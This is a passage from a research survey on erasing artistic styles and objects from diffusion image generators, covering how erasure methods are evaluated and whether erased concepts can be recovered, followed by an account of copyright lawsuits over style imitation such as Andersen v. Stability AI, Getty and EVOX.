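CAPE's "style" directions respond to content just as strongly as to style. Swapping the positive and the negative should produce content directions, but these suppressed the style almost as well. Even random directions achieved more than 60 per cent of the effect. The team acknowledges that style and content share a lot of structure in these features. CAPE may still be useful for weakening brushwork, but it does not seem to have isolated network activity that carries only style.

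The team also expects CAPE to have more trouble with styles that depend on distorted shapes or distinctive composition. Modigliani's long faces would be an example. CAPE did weaken Van Gogh's swirls in an example from FLUX, but the FLUX version works much like a negative prompt. It subtracts most of the difference that his name makes to the model's predictions, whether or not that difference lies along the chosen directions.

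### An erasure that hardly changes Picasso

*Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (Upman, Jain and Gowda, 2026) reports the most optimistic results. Its method, CARE, builds on AdaVD, which also works while the model runs. AdaVD removes the part of the cross-attention value vectors that lies along $t$, the direction of the erased name. But $t$ may include features that Van Gogh shares with other painters.

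CARE therefore uses a few retained concepts as anchors, usually six. It stacks their value vectors in a matrix $B$ with $M$ rows and calculates a new direction:

$$d=\Big(\frac1M B^TB+\gamma I\Big)^{-1}t,\qquad v'=v-\delta\,\frac{\langle d,v\rangle}{\langle d,d\rangle}\,d.$$

The inverse shrinks whatever $t$ has in common with the anchors. The gate $\delta$ is close to zero unless $v$ resembles the erased name.

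Suppose the first number in a vector stands for something unique to Van Gogh and the second for thick paint, which he shares with others. Let $t=(1,1)$, with a single anchor $(0,1)$ and $\gamma=0.2$. The new direction $d$ is $(5,\,0.83)$, which mostly represents what is unique to Van Gogh. With the gate fully open, removing $t$ from a retained painter's vector $(0,1)$ would give $(-0.5,\,0.5)$, which loses half of the thick paint. Removing $d$ instead gives about $(-0.16,\,0.97)$, which loses almost none.

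Upman and colleagues erased Van Gogh's style from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and measured the effect on four other artists' styles with FID, which compares two sets of pictures by the average and spread of the features a recognition network finds in them. An FID of zero means no difference.

| Method | CLIP score, Van Gogh | FID, Picasso | FID, Monet | FID, Warhol | FID, Caravaggio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
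| Unedited | 29.2 | – | – | – | – |
| MACE | 27.7 | 65.8 | 69.8 | 83.4 | 75.4 |
| SPM | 24.8 | 62.3 | 32.3 | 58.3 | 61.5 |
| AdaVD | 24.9 | 6.8 | 2.7 | 8.4 | 6.8 |
| CARE | 23.6 | 5.9 | 2.4 | 8.6 | 4.8 |

CARE lowered Van Gogh's score the most and changed the other artists far less than MACE or SPM did. The team copied the other methods' results from AdaVD's evaluation instead of rerunning them, but the gap is too wide for small differences in procedure to explain.

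AdaVD's figures are nearly as good, so most of that gap was there before CARE added its anchors. The gate is probably the reason. A prompt for a Picasso doesn't resemble "Van Gogh" closely enough to open it, so the model runs almost as if nobody had edited it. This protects Picasso well and shows that the two names are easy to tell apart in the prompt, but it doesn't show that the model produces the two styles with separate mechanisms.

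The results for erasing Van Gogh also don't show whether the picture keeps its subject. A low CLIP score shows that the image no longer matches the Van Gogh prompt, but not whether a prompt for a Van Gogh café still produces a café.

### Can four artists reveal the damage?

Testing four artists would be enough to detect an erasure that damaged every style about equally, so CARE's low FIDs are evidence against heavy damage of that kind. Patchy damage is harder to find. If an erasure ruined the styles of 5 per cent of the other artists, four artists chosen at random would all look fine 81 per cent of the time ($0.95^4$). The chance of missing the damage falls to 29 per cent with 24 artists and to below 1 per cent with 100.

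Testing the styles closest to the erased one would be more efficient than testing styles at random, but Picasso, Warhol and Caravaggio are not especially close to Van Gogh. There is some evidence that AdaVD protects concepts less well when they are similar to the erased one. When Shi and colleagues used it to erase the Chesapeake Bay retriever, recognition of other dog breeds fell from 100 per cent in the unedited model to 61 per cent. Across the ten methods they tried, including their own, this figure ranged from 42 to 79 per cent. A comparable test for Van Gogh would include Paul Gauguin and Émile Bernard, who worked alongside him.

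CARE's mathematical guarantee is also limited. In its strictest form, the method leaves every combination of the anchors unchanged, but six anchors cover at most six dimensions of a much larger space. Most other styles therefore fall outside the guarantee, although some may still remain unchanged. Choosing anchors close to the target isn't a simple fix. When Upman and colleagues erased Bruce Lee using related people as anchors, the erasure was weaker and did more damage to images of another actor.

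*SELECT* (2025) uses a larger sample of 200 artists, split into those to erase and those to keep. It reports the retained artists' CLIP score minus the erased artists' score. This difference can hide damage to the retained artists. If their score falls by one point and the erased artists' score falls by three, the difference still rises by two. In the actual test, *SELECT* improved the difference while the retained artists' scores fell slightly.

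### Similar artists and similar objects

In *Erasing More Than Intended?*, Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025) tested whether erasing a concept also affects similar ones. Their benchmark, EraseBench, covers more than 100 concepts. It includes artists whose styles resemble those of 15 erased artists, such as Cézanne and Bernard for Van Gogh, and objects that look like the erased ones, such as tigers for cats. The team used CLIP to check whether pictures of these similar concepts were still recognisable.

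| Method | Similar artists recognised (%) | Similar objects recognised (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 69.0 | 85.0 |
| UCE | 61.0 | 82.7 |
| MACE | 49.2 | 66.4 |
| ESD | 40.3 | 65.9 |
| AdvUnlearn | 27.4 | 64.3 |
| Receler | 22.8 | 65.4 |

Every method reduced recognition of similar artists more than recognition of similar objects. Compared with the unedited model, recognition fell by 12 to 67 per cent for artists and by 3 to 24 per cent for objects. In the team's examples, erasing Hieronymus Bosch stopped the model from capturing the style of Albrecht Altdorfer, and erasing Degas noticeably changed its imitations of Mary Cassatt.

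These results are compatible with CAPE's finding that the damage spreads evenly. EraseBench measures the damage to neighbouring styles but doesn't include distant ones, so it can't show whether those are damaged just as much. The comparison with objects also depends on which neighbours the team chose. A tiger is easier to tell from a cat than Bernard's style is from Van Gogh's, and the results for dog breeds show that objects can also be badly damaged when the categories are narrow enough.

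UCE did best here but very badly on UnlearnCanvas. The two teams used different versions of the generator, and Amara's team replaced each erased concept with an empty prompt. UCE's result also depends on the list of names to preserve. Whatever the cause, neither result is enough to judge UCE in general, let alone how separable styles are.

Amara and colleagues then tried to reduce the damage by adding similar concepts to the retained list. When they erased "cat" and protected tigers and panthers, those animals came out better but still distorted. As they protected more similar concepts, cats began to reappear. When erasing Van Gogh, they steered the model towards "Post-Impressionism" instead of an empty prompt, but this didn't reliably protect similar styles. A model can't completely erase one painter's style without affecting another's if the two share most of their recognisable features.

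Some damage comes from the training target and is easier to avoid. When Pham and colleagues erased five objects with ordinary ESD, the model still produced the retained objects 47 per cent of the time. When they used paired prompts, with the same context in both prompts, the rate rose to 73 per cent and the erasure became more effective.

### Pictures that contain the right objects in the wrong colours

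Most of these tests check whether a picture contains a recognisable style or object. A model can pass them and still be worse at following a prompt. *Erasure or Erosion?* (Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 versions of erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, all aimed at removing nudity. The edited models were given harmless prompts such as "a green banana and a brown dog".

ESD reduced accuracy only slightly on prompts for a single object, from 0.93 to 0.90, but more on prompts for two objects, from 0.35 to 0.24. On a separate test of matching colours to objects, ESD's score fell by 27 per cent. UnlearnCanvas wouldn't detect this kind of damage, because each of its pictures features one kind of object.

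SalUn and EraseDiff preserved objects well on UnlearnCanvas but did much worse here. SalUn's average score across eight skills fell by 48 per cent and EraseDiff's by 84 per cent. Removing nudity may be more destructive than removing a style, or UnlearnCanvas may understate the damage these methods do, because it checks only the styles and objects on which the team had just fine-tuned the model.

Erasing an object can also change how the model uses the other words in a prompt. *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Saha, Saha and colleagues, 2025) found that after a model lost the concept "couch", a prompt for a blue couch and a potted plant could produce a blue plant. Such leaks rose by 17 to 26 per cent, depending on the erasure method. Across 5,056 prompts describing everyday objects, the six methods tested reduced accuracy on retained concepts from about 92 per cent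 to between 53 and 68 per cent, with the largest losses among concepts close to the erased one.

A concept can sometimes be removed without heavy losses elsewhere. In tests by Komaei Koma and colleagues, the ACE method stopped nudity in 99.5 per cent of cases with no average loss across the eight skills, although the score for placing objects correctly fell by 31 per cent. Repeating these tests after erasing a painter would show whether a generator that no longer imitates Van Gogh can still follow a prompt such as "a green banana next to a brown dog".

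## Does the ability to imitate go away with the style?

A generator that stops responding to "Van Gogh" may have lost the ability to paint like Van Gogh, or only the link between his name and that ability. The picture can look the same either way, so a low CLIP or CSD score after an erasure doesn't show which has happened. If the erasure only cut the link, it shows that engineers can isolate a name, which is much easier than isolating a style.

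### Why Greg Rutkowski's name stopped working

In November 2022, Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2.0, and users noticed that adding "in the style of Greg Rutkowski" to a prompt no longer gave the expected look. Some critics suggested the company had removed artists' work from the training data. The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests* reports that the company's founder, Emad Mostaque, denied this and said the cause was a new text encoder.

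Version 1 used OpenAI's CLIP, whose training data OpenAI has not published. Version 2.0 used OpenCLIP, which the research group LAION trained on public data. Mostaque said that OpenAI's data had "loads of celebrities and artists" and LAION's did not. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Stable Diffusion 2 Is Not What Users Expected—Or Wanted* likewise explains that the artworks were still in the data, but the encoder could no longer connect them with the artists' names.

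This is plausible because OpenAI's CLIP had probably learned to associate Rutkowski's name with fantasy painting before the image network's training began, leaving that network much less to learn.

Besides the new encoder, Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion 2.0 Release* describes a new training set, chosen for its aesthetic quality and filtered to remove adult content. The model card on Azure AI calls the filter's threshold conservative. In December Stability AI released version 2.1, with the same type of encoder, and said it was much better at various art styles. Its *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) attributes the differences to more data, more training and a less restrictive filter. The encoder therefore can't explain everything that version 2.0 had lost.

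It may still explain the weaker imitation of Rutkowski. *Stable Diffusion 1 vs 2* (O'Connor, 2022) found in an informal comparison that version 2.1 still imitated him less well than version 1.5. Mostaque's account of version 2.0 also casts doubt on the news report that version 2.1's training data left out Rutkowski's work.

Users had two main ways to get artistic styles back. They could describe a look without naming an artist, which O'Connor found produced stylised pictures, though worse ones than version 1.5. They could also fine-tune the model on an artist's pictures, as Mostaque recommended, saying that adding content to a model was much easier than removing it. Neither method shows whether version 2.0 could already imitate Rutkowski's style. A description may produce only generic fantasy art, and fine-tuning trains the model on his pictures again, so it could be learning his style from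 scratch.

### Learning to paint from photographs

In *Opt-In Art*, Ren, Materzyńska and colleagues (2024) trained a generator almost entirely on photographs to find out how much a model can learn from scratch. They started with about 10 million captioned photographs and removed those with art-related words in the caption, then those that CLIP matched too closely with terms such as "painting" or "pop art", which left 9.11 million. One of the researchers checked a random sample of 10,000 and found art in 71, mostly sculptures, logos and installation art, compared with 315 before filtering.

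At that rate, the full dataset would contain about 65,000 pictures with some art in them. The sample contained no paintings, but the full dataset could contain up to about 2,700 (at 95 per cent confidence). That is very few compared with the training data for Stable Diffusion 1.4, which the team estimates included over 191 million pictures of art.

The model, Blank Canvas Diffusion, has nearly the same design as Stable Diffusion 1.4. The team replaced CLIP with BERT, a language model trained only on text, because CLIP's training data included paintings. BERT's training text may still have mentioned that Van Gogh used thick paint.

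They then trained a LoRA adapter for each of 17 artists, including Van Gogh, Klimt, Picasso and Lichtenstein, using between 9 and 50 paintings per artist. Each painting had a caption describing its content, followed by "in the style of V* art", where V* is a made-up word. The training objective has two parts:

$$L=\lVert\epsilon_{\theta+\theta'}(x_t,c^*,t)-\epsilon\rVert^2+w\,\lVert\epsilon_{\theta+\theta'}(x_t,c,t)-\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t)\rVert^2.$$

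Here $\theta$ is the original model, $\theta'$ is the adapter, $c^*$ is the caption with the style phrase and $c$ is the caption without it. The first part trains the model to reproduce the paintings. The second penalises the adapter for changing the model's prediction when the style phrase is missing, so it has to tie what it learns to that phrase. With $w=50$, the second part raised the average CSD score from 0.14 to 0.29 when the team used the adapters to repaint existing pictures. Adapters in only the U-Net's expanding half also worked better than adapters in the whole network (0.29 against 0.26), which fits the evidence that this half contains the style block in Stable Diffusion XL.

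When Ren and colleagues generated new pictures from prompts, the adapters had a CSD score of 0.34 for style, compared with 0.22 for Stable Diffusion 1.4 prompted with the artist's name. These scores aren't directly comparable with the cut-offs of 0.5 and 0.8 that Somepalli and colleagues suggested, because Ren and colleagues averaged the scores for separate paintings instead of using a single prototype. In a study with 42 participants, people who saw three of the artist's works preferred the adapter's picture 76.2 per cent of the time.

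The comparison favours the adapters, which had trained on the artist's paintings, while Stable Diffusion was given only the artist's name. The adapters' pictures also matched the content of the prompt less well, with a CLIP score of 0.21 against 0.26. Some of that gap probably comes from the photograph-only model itself, which also followed ordinary prompts less closely. The team chose paintings that were consistent in content as well as in colour and brushwork, so the adapters could have learned some of each artist's usual subjects.

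The team also trained an adapter on 11 works by the painter Alan Kenny, with his permission, and showed him the images it generated. Kenny said that people who knew his work would recognise it in these images, particularly in the gradation of shapes and landscape, but he called the composition "weak".

Ren and colleagues then estimated which training pictures had most influenced the results. For a Picasso-style picture, the top five were all paintings from the adapter's training set, but for pictures in the styles of Matisse and Lichtenstein, they were all photographs. The attribution method is approximate, but this suggests that the model builds new styles partly from colours and shapes it learned from ordinary scenes.

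### What does seeing art leave behind?

Another experiment in the same study suggests that art in the training data still makes a difference. It used StyleAligned, which gives the generator one reference picture and lets the new picture draw on the reference's features through attention. StyleAligned doesn't train the model's weights, so it depends on what the model can already do. It scored 0.47 for style on Stable Diffusion 1.4 but only 0.22 on the photograph-only model. When people compared its pictures from Stable Diffusion with the adapter's, they chose the adapter's only 31.5 per cent of the time.

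A smaller comparison with five artists included StyleID, the other method that needs no training:

| Method | Style score, photograph-only model | Style score, Stable Diffusion 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Adapter, about 15 paintings per artist | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| StyleAligned, one reference picture | 0.12 | 0.43 |
| StyleID, one reference picture | 0.11 | 0.29 |

Both methods that need no training did much better on Stable Diffusion, which had seen art, while the adapter did better on the team's own model, which hadn't. This is probably because the team had developed the adapter for its own model, and the settings suited Stable Diffusion less well. It would be surprising if seeing art made a model worse at learning a style.

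Training on art therefore seems to give a model a general ability to paint, which it can apply to a style from a single example. Some of the gap may also arise because Stable Diffusion 1.4 was trained on about 600 million pictures of all kinds and is a stronger model overall. Training a model on 600 million photographs would show how much of the gap comes from art.

A third check is the most useful for judging erasure. Ren and colleagues used textual inversion, which searches for a text vector that makes a model produce a given look, with Van Gogh's paintings as the target. The search worked on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and failed on the photograph-only model. A text vector seems to hold too little information to teach a model a new way of painting, so when the search succeeds, the model probably had the ability already. The evidence is a set of example pictures for one artist, but the photograph-only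 model serves as a control, which most tests of erasure lack.

### Is an erased concept gone or only suppressed?

*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* distinguishes two possible effects of erasure. Guidance-based avoidance steers the model away from a concept it could still produce, while destruction-based removal makes the model unlikely to produce the concept at all. The researchers erased ten kinds of object and three styles (Van Gogh, Picasso and Warhol) and applied several tests to each model. The table gives the proportion of pictures in which a classifier recognised the erased concept, averaged over all 13.

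| Method | Erased concept, ordinary prompts (%) | Erased concept, after textual inversion (%) | Unrelated concepts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 71.2 | 75.0 |
| ESD, cross-attention only | 3.6 | 65.9 | 71.3 |
| ESD, other weights only | 1.0 | 31.8 | 70.4 |
| Task vectors | 2.2 | 6.2 | 60.4 |
| STEREO | 0.0 | 6.3 | 52.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 0.6 | 52.2 |

STEREO searches for inputs that still produce the concept and trains the model against them. Gradient ascent trains the model directly to do worse on pictures of the concept. With ordinary prompts, all six methods seem to work. But after UCE or the cross-attention version of ESD, a suitable text vector brings the concept back most of the time, so the model kept much of its ability to produce it. This supports the suspicion that the cross-attention version of ESD mainly disconnects the name from the concept.

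The methods that resisted recovery did more damage to unrelated concepts. After gradient ascent, the classifier recognised those concepts only about half the time, so some of that method's resistance may come from general damage to the model.

Two other tests gave the model part of a picture to work from, either one with a piece missing or one that the original model had partly denoised. The model edited with task vectors resisted textual inversion but could still fill in a missing part of *The Starry Night* recognisably. This is weaker evidence that it remembered Van Gogh, because the visible part of the painting already shows the swirls. When models filled in missing pieces, the classifier was also applied to the whole picture, including the original part, which may be why it recognised the concept at least 60 per cent of the time with every method. A model trained only on photographs might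 also be able to continue the swirls, and testing one would show how much of the result comes from the picture supplied.

### Supplying the missing signal

*What Remains After Concept Erasure?* (Shi, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a more recent test, which changes the activity inside the network. The researchers recorded how the activity of the original Stable Diffusion 1.4 changes when a prompt names a concept. They then added a fixed version of that change, using only a few dozen sparse-autoencoder features, to models from which the concept had been erased. They counted the concept as recovered if it reappeared much more often than it did with random features.

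By this standard, the researchers recovered objects and nudity in 26 of 28 cases but artists' styles in only 5 of 19. All five style recoveries were of Seurat, whose dots make his style unusually easy to detect. In two of them, the result depended on whether the classifier could answer "pointillism" instead, so the model may have recovered the dots more than Seurat's own style. The researchers never recovered the styles of Van Gogh, Monet or Ernst Ludwig Kirchner. These counts take the better of two runs for each case.

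Another of the team's experiments suggests that the problem here was the features, rather than styles being easier to remove than objects. When the researchers added the whole average change in activity instead of a few features, the brushwork of Van Gogh, Monet and Kirchner came back. Across all 19 style cases, the classifier recognised the style in 37 per cent of pictures, compared with 24 per cent for the selected features and 71 per cent for the original model. Features for a different concept reached only 9 per cent, so adding just any signal wasn't enough. This fits the evidence that a style involves many features, few of which carry much of it alone.

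The added signal comes from the original model, so its effect doesn't prove that the erased model retained the style. Shi and colleagues found that the signal could produce a concept even when the prompt didn't mention that concept, and they leave open how much information remains after erasure. But a fixed signal can't specify where each brushstroke goes, so the erased model probably still had some ability to turn the signal into brushwork. That would be expected, because five of the six erasure methods changed only cross-attention weights.

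*TINA+* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also concludes that erasure often cuts a concept's link to the text while leaving the visual knowledge in place. But it found that a badly designed test can seem to recover a concept even from a network with random weights.

### Styles that return, and styles that a model learns again

*Erased or Dormant?* (2025) fine-tunes erased models on pictures of the erased concept. The concept comes back, which the paper takes as a sign that the erasure left its representation largely intact. However, *Opt-In Art* shows that a model that has seen almost no art can also learn a style from a few dozen paintings, so the concept's return alone isn't enough evidence. It would be better evidence if the erased model relearned a style faster than a model that never knew it.

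Fine-tuning on something unrelated avoids this problem. *Unstable Unlearning* (2024) describes cases in which further training brings back a forgotten concept, and calls this "concept resurgence". *Projected Gradient Unlearning for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) cites a study by George and colleagues in which fine-tuning on arbitrary concepts revived erased content with every method they examined.

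Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Erased but Recoverable*, measured the effect by erasing guns from models and then fine-tuning them on four pictures of a dog. With ESD, the proportion of tests that produced a gun rose from 2 per cent to 24 per cent after one common kind of fine-tuning and to 6 per cent after training a LoRA adapter. With UCE, it rose from 8 to 10 per cent with both kinds of training, which could be noise. The dog pictures contain no information about guns, so whatever came back must already have been in the model.

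Li and colleagues suggest that an erasure may be easy to undo if it relies on changing attention heads that change little during fine-tuning. In an erased model, the output of these stable heads ends up closer to that of the original model than other heads' output does. Their method, SHACE, leaves the 30 most stable heads unchanged. The figure for guns then rose only from 0 to 6 per cent, compared with 34 per cent when the method protected no heads. However, protecting 30 random heads, or the 30 least stable, limited the figure to 4 per cent. Choosing the stable heads helped only against inputs designed to defeat the erasure, so the explanation is only partly supported. Li and colleagues also tested Van Gogh's style and report a similar trade-off between suppressing a concept, keeping it suppressed and preserving everything else.

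### What would show that a style is gone?

The best evidence would come from comparing the erased model with a control model of the same design, trained on the same data minus the artist's work. If the erasure removed the style completely, the two should behave alike. Textual inversion should fail on both, a single reference picture should help both equally, and further training on pictures of dogs should not bring the style back in either.

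The comparison could also make relearning informative. Suppose that the control needs $n_{\text{control}}$ training steps on Van Gogh's paintings to reach a certain CSD score, and the erased model needs $n_{\text{erased}}$. The saving is

$$1-\frac{n_{\text{erased}}}{n_{\text{control}}}.$$

If the control takes 1,000 steps to learn Van Gogh's style and the erased model takes 200, the saving is 0.8, and the erased model probably retained most of what it had learned about the style. A saving near zero would suggest that the style was gone. A negative saving would mean that the erased model learns the style more slowly than a model never trained on Van Gogh, which would suggest that the erasure damaged it.

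Blank Canvas Diffusion can't serve as this control because it was trained on almost no art. A model trained on Gauguin and Bernard should learn Van Gogh's style faster than one trained only on photographs, even if its training data included no Van Goghs. The right control would be trained on other painters' work, but not on Van Gogh's paintings or on copies and imitations of them. Training such a model at full size would be expensive, but researchers could train a smaller one.

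Methods that act only while the model runs, such as Zhang and colleagues' CAPE, would fail this comparison by design because they leave the weights unchanged. Methods that change the weights could pass it, but the model could still relearn the style. Li and colleagues say that no existing method of this kind, including their own, can guarantee against deliberate relearning, and they call this an unsolved problem. For styles, removing knowledge may not solve it, because even the ideal control could probably learn to imitate Van Gogh from a few dozen of his paintings.

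## What do disputes over style imitation turn on?

Greg Rutkowski and Kelly McKernan, whose styles researchers have used to test image generators, are suing the companies behind Stable Diffusion and related products. They and eight other artists object that anyone can type their names into a generator and get new pictures in their styles. Copyright generally doesn't protect a style, so their lawyers have to argue about other things, such as the copying of pictures for training, what the trained model contains, and how companies use artists' names.

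### Why copyright doesn't protect a style

Copyright protects the expression in a particular work, and US law expressly excludes ideas, methods and concepts. Courts usually treat style as an idea. A fantasy painter can stop someone from copying a particular painting of a dragon, but can't stop others from painting their own dragons in the same dark colours and loose brushwork.

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 1* (July 2024) is mainly about imitations of people's faces and voices, but it ends with a short chapter on artistic style. The Office argues against protecting style because copyright excludes ideas and because, in most cases, the elements of an artist's style are hard to define separately from a particular work. Research on measuring style supports the second reason, since a style's boundaries differ depending on whether they are set by Gram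 matrices, CSD or art historians. The Office also cites an argument from Google and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, that later artists need to be free to build on existing styles.

Scholars disagree about how firm the rule against copyrighting style is. Pamela Samuelson told the Copyright Office that a style is far too abstract to protect if people can identify it only by looking at several works together. CSD identifies styles this way, by averaging many of an artist's paintings. Benjamin Sobel argues that some of what people call style is copyrightable some of the time, and that courts regularly protect interests that span several works. The disagreement is partly about what "style" covers. Thick paint is a technique that anyone can use, but a distinctive arrangement of figures, colours and light may be part of a painting's expression.

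The Office took the artists' complaints seriously. One artist told it that in November 2023, the top Google result for Kelly McKernan was an AI-generated imitation. Others pointed out that human imitators need time to make each picture, while a generator can produce a virtually unlimited supply. But the Office decided against recommending a new federal right covering style, and said it might reconsider if existing laws prove inadequate.

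Those laws include the Lanham Act, which covers trademarks and false claims about who made or endorsed a product, and state laws on the commercial use of a person's identity. Some courts have extended the state laws to an athlete's style of play or a singer's style of performance, although a New York court read its state's law more narrowly. These cases are about performers, and extending them to painters would mean treating a painter's brushwork as part of the painter's identity. Adobe has proposed a new law that would let artists sue people who use AI to intentionally imitate their personal style for commercial gain.

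### Can imitation count against a developer anyway?

A style that copyright doesn't protect can still matter when a court decides whether training was lawful. US law allows some unlicensed copying as "fair use". According to *Midjourney strikes back* (Grant, 2026), courts weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the original work, how much the user copied and the effect on the market for the original.

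The Copyright Office discussed these factors in a report on training, released in pre-publication form in May 2025. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Weighs in on AI and Fair Use* (2025) quotes its view that training on a large and diverse dataset "will often be transformative", meaning that it gives the copied works a new purpose. That view favours developers, but Lowenstein Sandler's *US Copyright Office Releases Long-Awaited Report on Generative AI Training* quotes another passage, in which the Office says that imitating a creator's style may affect that creator's market even if no output closely resembles a particular work. On this view, artists can't sue over the imitation itself, but they can use it as evidence that copying their pictures for training was unfair.

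Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm, notes that this idea appears neither in the Copyright Act nor in controlling court decisions, and expects technology companies to attack it. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *US Copyright Issues Pre-Publication Version of 3rd Report on AI Training* (2025) objects to a related argument about AI-generated music, pointing out that fraudsters manipulated streaming royalties before AI and that ruling against an AI company is unlikely to stop them. A similar objection applies to pictures, because users can teach a model an artist's style from a few dozen paintings even if the developer leaves that artist's work out of the training data.

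The argument about market harm also depends on whether training on an artist's work is what enables a model to imitate it. The Office refers to imitation "made possible by" the use of a work in training, but a model might learn much of Rutkowski's manner from other people's imitations or from similar fantasy painters. Settling this would take a control model trained without his pictures, like the one needed to check an erasure.

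In some earlier AI cases, courts accepted training as fair use partly because the owners of the works hadn't proved market harm, according to a lawyer Grant quotes. But in September 2026, a federal appeals court upheld a ruling that the AI company Ross Intelligence had infringed copyright by training its legal research service on material from its rival Westlaw, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides With Thomson Reuters In Battle Over AI Training* (2026). Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* notes that the court stressed this wasn't a generative AI case. Whether training an image generator is fair use is therefore still an open question.

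### The artists' case against Stability AI and Midjourney

The artists filed *Andersen v. Stability AI* in January 2023. The defendants are Stability AI, Runway (which helped develop Stable Diffusion), Midjourney, and the art-sharing site DeviantArt, which offers a generator based on Stable Diffusion. In October 2023, Judge William Orrick of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California dismissed every claim except one, that Stability AI had directly infringed copyright by copying pictures for training. The artists then rewrote their complaint, and Orrick ruled on the new version in *Andersen v. Stability AI Ltd* (2024).

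| Claim | Defendants | Result in August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright infringement | all four | goes ahead |
| False endorsement and imitation of trade dress | Midjourney | goes ahead |
| Removing or falsifying copyright information | Stability AI, Runway, Midjourney | dismissed |
| Unjust enrichment | all four | dismissed |
| Breach of contract | DeviantArt | dismissed |

At this stage, the judge had to accept the artists' factual allegations as true, so the surviving claims are plausible but not proven.

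The artists' unjust enrichment claim shows how hard it is to sue over style directly. In their written argument, they said the claim was mainly about Stability AI's ability to mimic their styles and benefit from their reputations. But their complaint had based it on the use of their works, and the judge held that copyright law already covers that. He let them bring the claim against Stability AI once more if they had a theory that went beyond copyright.

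The claim about trade dress comes closest to protecting a style. Trade dress is the distinctive look by which buyers recognize who made a product. Midjourney's chief executive posted a list of 4,700 artists and promoted it as describing the styles Midjourney could produce. Five of the plaintiffs were on the list. They allege that CLIP, the text encoder, acts as a "trade dress database" from which users can call up each artist's look.

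Midjourney replied that the artists were trying to monopolise general ways of drawing. The judge agreed that the artists have no rights over "simple, cartoony drawings" or "gritty fantasy paintings" as such, but he considered the listed elements together with the use of the artists' names and the allegations about CLIP. He acknowledged that courts have almost always refused to treat an artist's style as a trademark, but thought those cases didn't readily fit this one.

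Experiments on generators only partly support the description of CLIP as a database. Rutkowski's name lost much of its effect after Stability AI changed the encoder, which suggests the encoder matters a great deal. But a search found no text vector that made the photograph-only model paint like Van Gogh, so CLIP seems to work more like an index to abilities the image network has learned. The entries for different artists also overlap, since erasing one artist's name often changes how the model responds to others.

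The trade dress claim may not depend on the database description being accurate. The artists have to show that buyers associate each look with its creator, and that Midjourney's conduct is likely to confuse those buyers. A high CSD score wouldn't establish this, because it could reflect a likeness that buyers don't notice. A survey of buyers would be more direct evidence.

The case has no trial date. PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026) reports that the judge has moved the next major hearing to 29 September 2027, when he will consider whether the artists can represent a larger class and whether he can decide any claims without a trial. Expert witnesses' opening reports are due on 8 December 2026, and evidence about how the models work will probably enter the case through them.

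### Does a trained model contain copies?

Some of the artists' copyright claims treat Stable Diffusion itself as an infringing copy, so that distributing the model also distributes their work. The judge said these claims depend on whether the model contains protected works "in some manner". He added that storing a work as a mathematical representation doesn't rule out infringement, just as a film is still a film on videotape.

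To support this claim, the artists quote Stability AI's former chief executive, who said the company had compressed 100,000 gigabytes of images into a two-gigabyte file that could recreate any of them. This can't be literally true of every picture. Stable Diffusion 1.4 was trained on about 600 million pictures, so a two-gigabyte file has about three bytes for each, enough to store the colour of one pixel. But the model could store a few pictures in much more detail than the rest.

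The artists and DeviantArt both cite a study by Nicholas Carlini. According to DeviantArt, Carlini tested Stable Diffusion 1.4 on 350,000 of the most repeated pictures in its training data and found 109 near-copies among the outputs, or about 0.03 per cent. The artists cite the study to show that the model can store pictures, while DeviantArt cites it to show that this rarely happens. The judge declined to settle the disagreement before the parties had presented evidence.

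Storing a painting is different from being able to paint in a style, but a prompt for a style can produce something close to a stored painting, as when a prompt with Warhol's name produced a near copy of the *Marilyn Diptych*. An artist with one very famous picture may therefore have a stronger copyright claim than an artist whose style the model imitates well on many new subjects.

In Britain, the photo agency Getty Images argued that a model can be an infringing copy without containing a copy. It claimed that Stable Diffusion was an "infringing copy" brought into the country but, as Burges Salmon's *Getty Images v Stability AI* explains, did not claim that the model stored its pictures. Getty had dropped its claim about training because it had no evidence that Stability AI trained the model in the UK. The High Court rejected the infringing-copy argument in November 2025.

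In December, a judge gave Getty permission to appeal because the question could have "far-reaching ramifications" for AI models and other software (Tobitt, 2025). Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* reported that the Court of Appeal would hear the case the year after the High Court's decision. The case is a poor test of how much diffusion models memorise because Getty didn't claim that the model stored its photographs.

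Getty is also suing Stability AI in California over more than 12 million photographs. In April 2026, a judge allowed most of the case to proceed, including the copyright and trademark claims, according to Bloomberg Law's *Getty's AI Copyright Suit Survives Stability's Bid for Dismissal* (2026).

### When is a likeness only a "look"?

EVOX Productions photographs nearly every model of car sold in the United States. In July 2026, it sued Stability AI, Runway, DeviantArt and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. EVOX's *Complaint for Copyright Infringement* (2026) lists the choices behind its photographs, including how far the wheels are turned, a camera at the height of the wheel wells, a white curved background, soft shadows under the car, and the sheen on the black tyres. EVOX says the combination makes every picture recognisable as EVOX's.

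Stability AI replies that EVOX is trying to protect a photographic "look" rather than expression, as PayAuthors' *Stability AI, Runway and DeviantArt move to dismiss EVOX's car-photo suit* (2026) reports. It also argues that the training was fair use, that EVOX sued too late, and that users, not the company, generate the pictures. Runway and DeviantArt make similar arguments and add that they didn't train the model. The court has scheduled a hearing for 11 January 2027.

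Both sides have a reasonable argument about the look of the photographs. A photographer's choices of angle and lighting can make a single photograph original enough for copyright. But EVOX says about 104,000 of its photographs were in the training data, and the more of them share the same choices, the more those choices resemble a general method. If a generator produces a car that EVOX never photographed, against a white background, the output may share only the method with EVOX's photographs. If the output shows the same car at the same angle with the same highlights, EVOX can compare it with a particular photograph.

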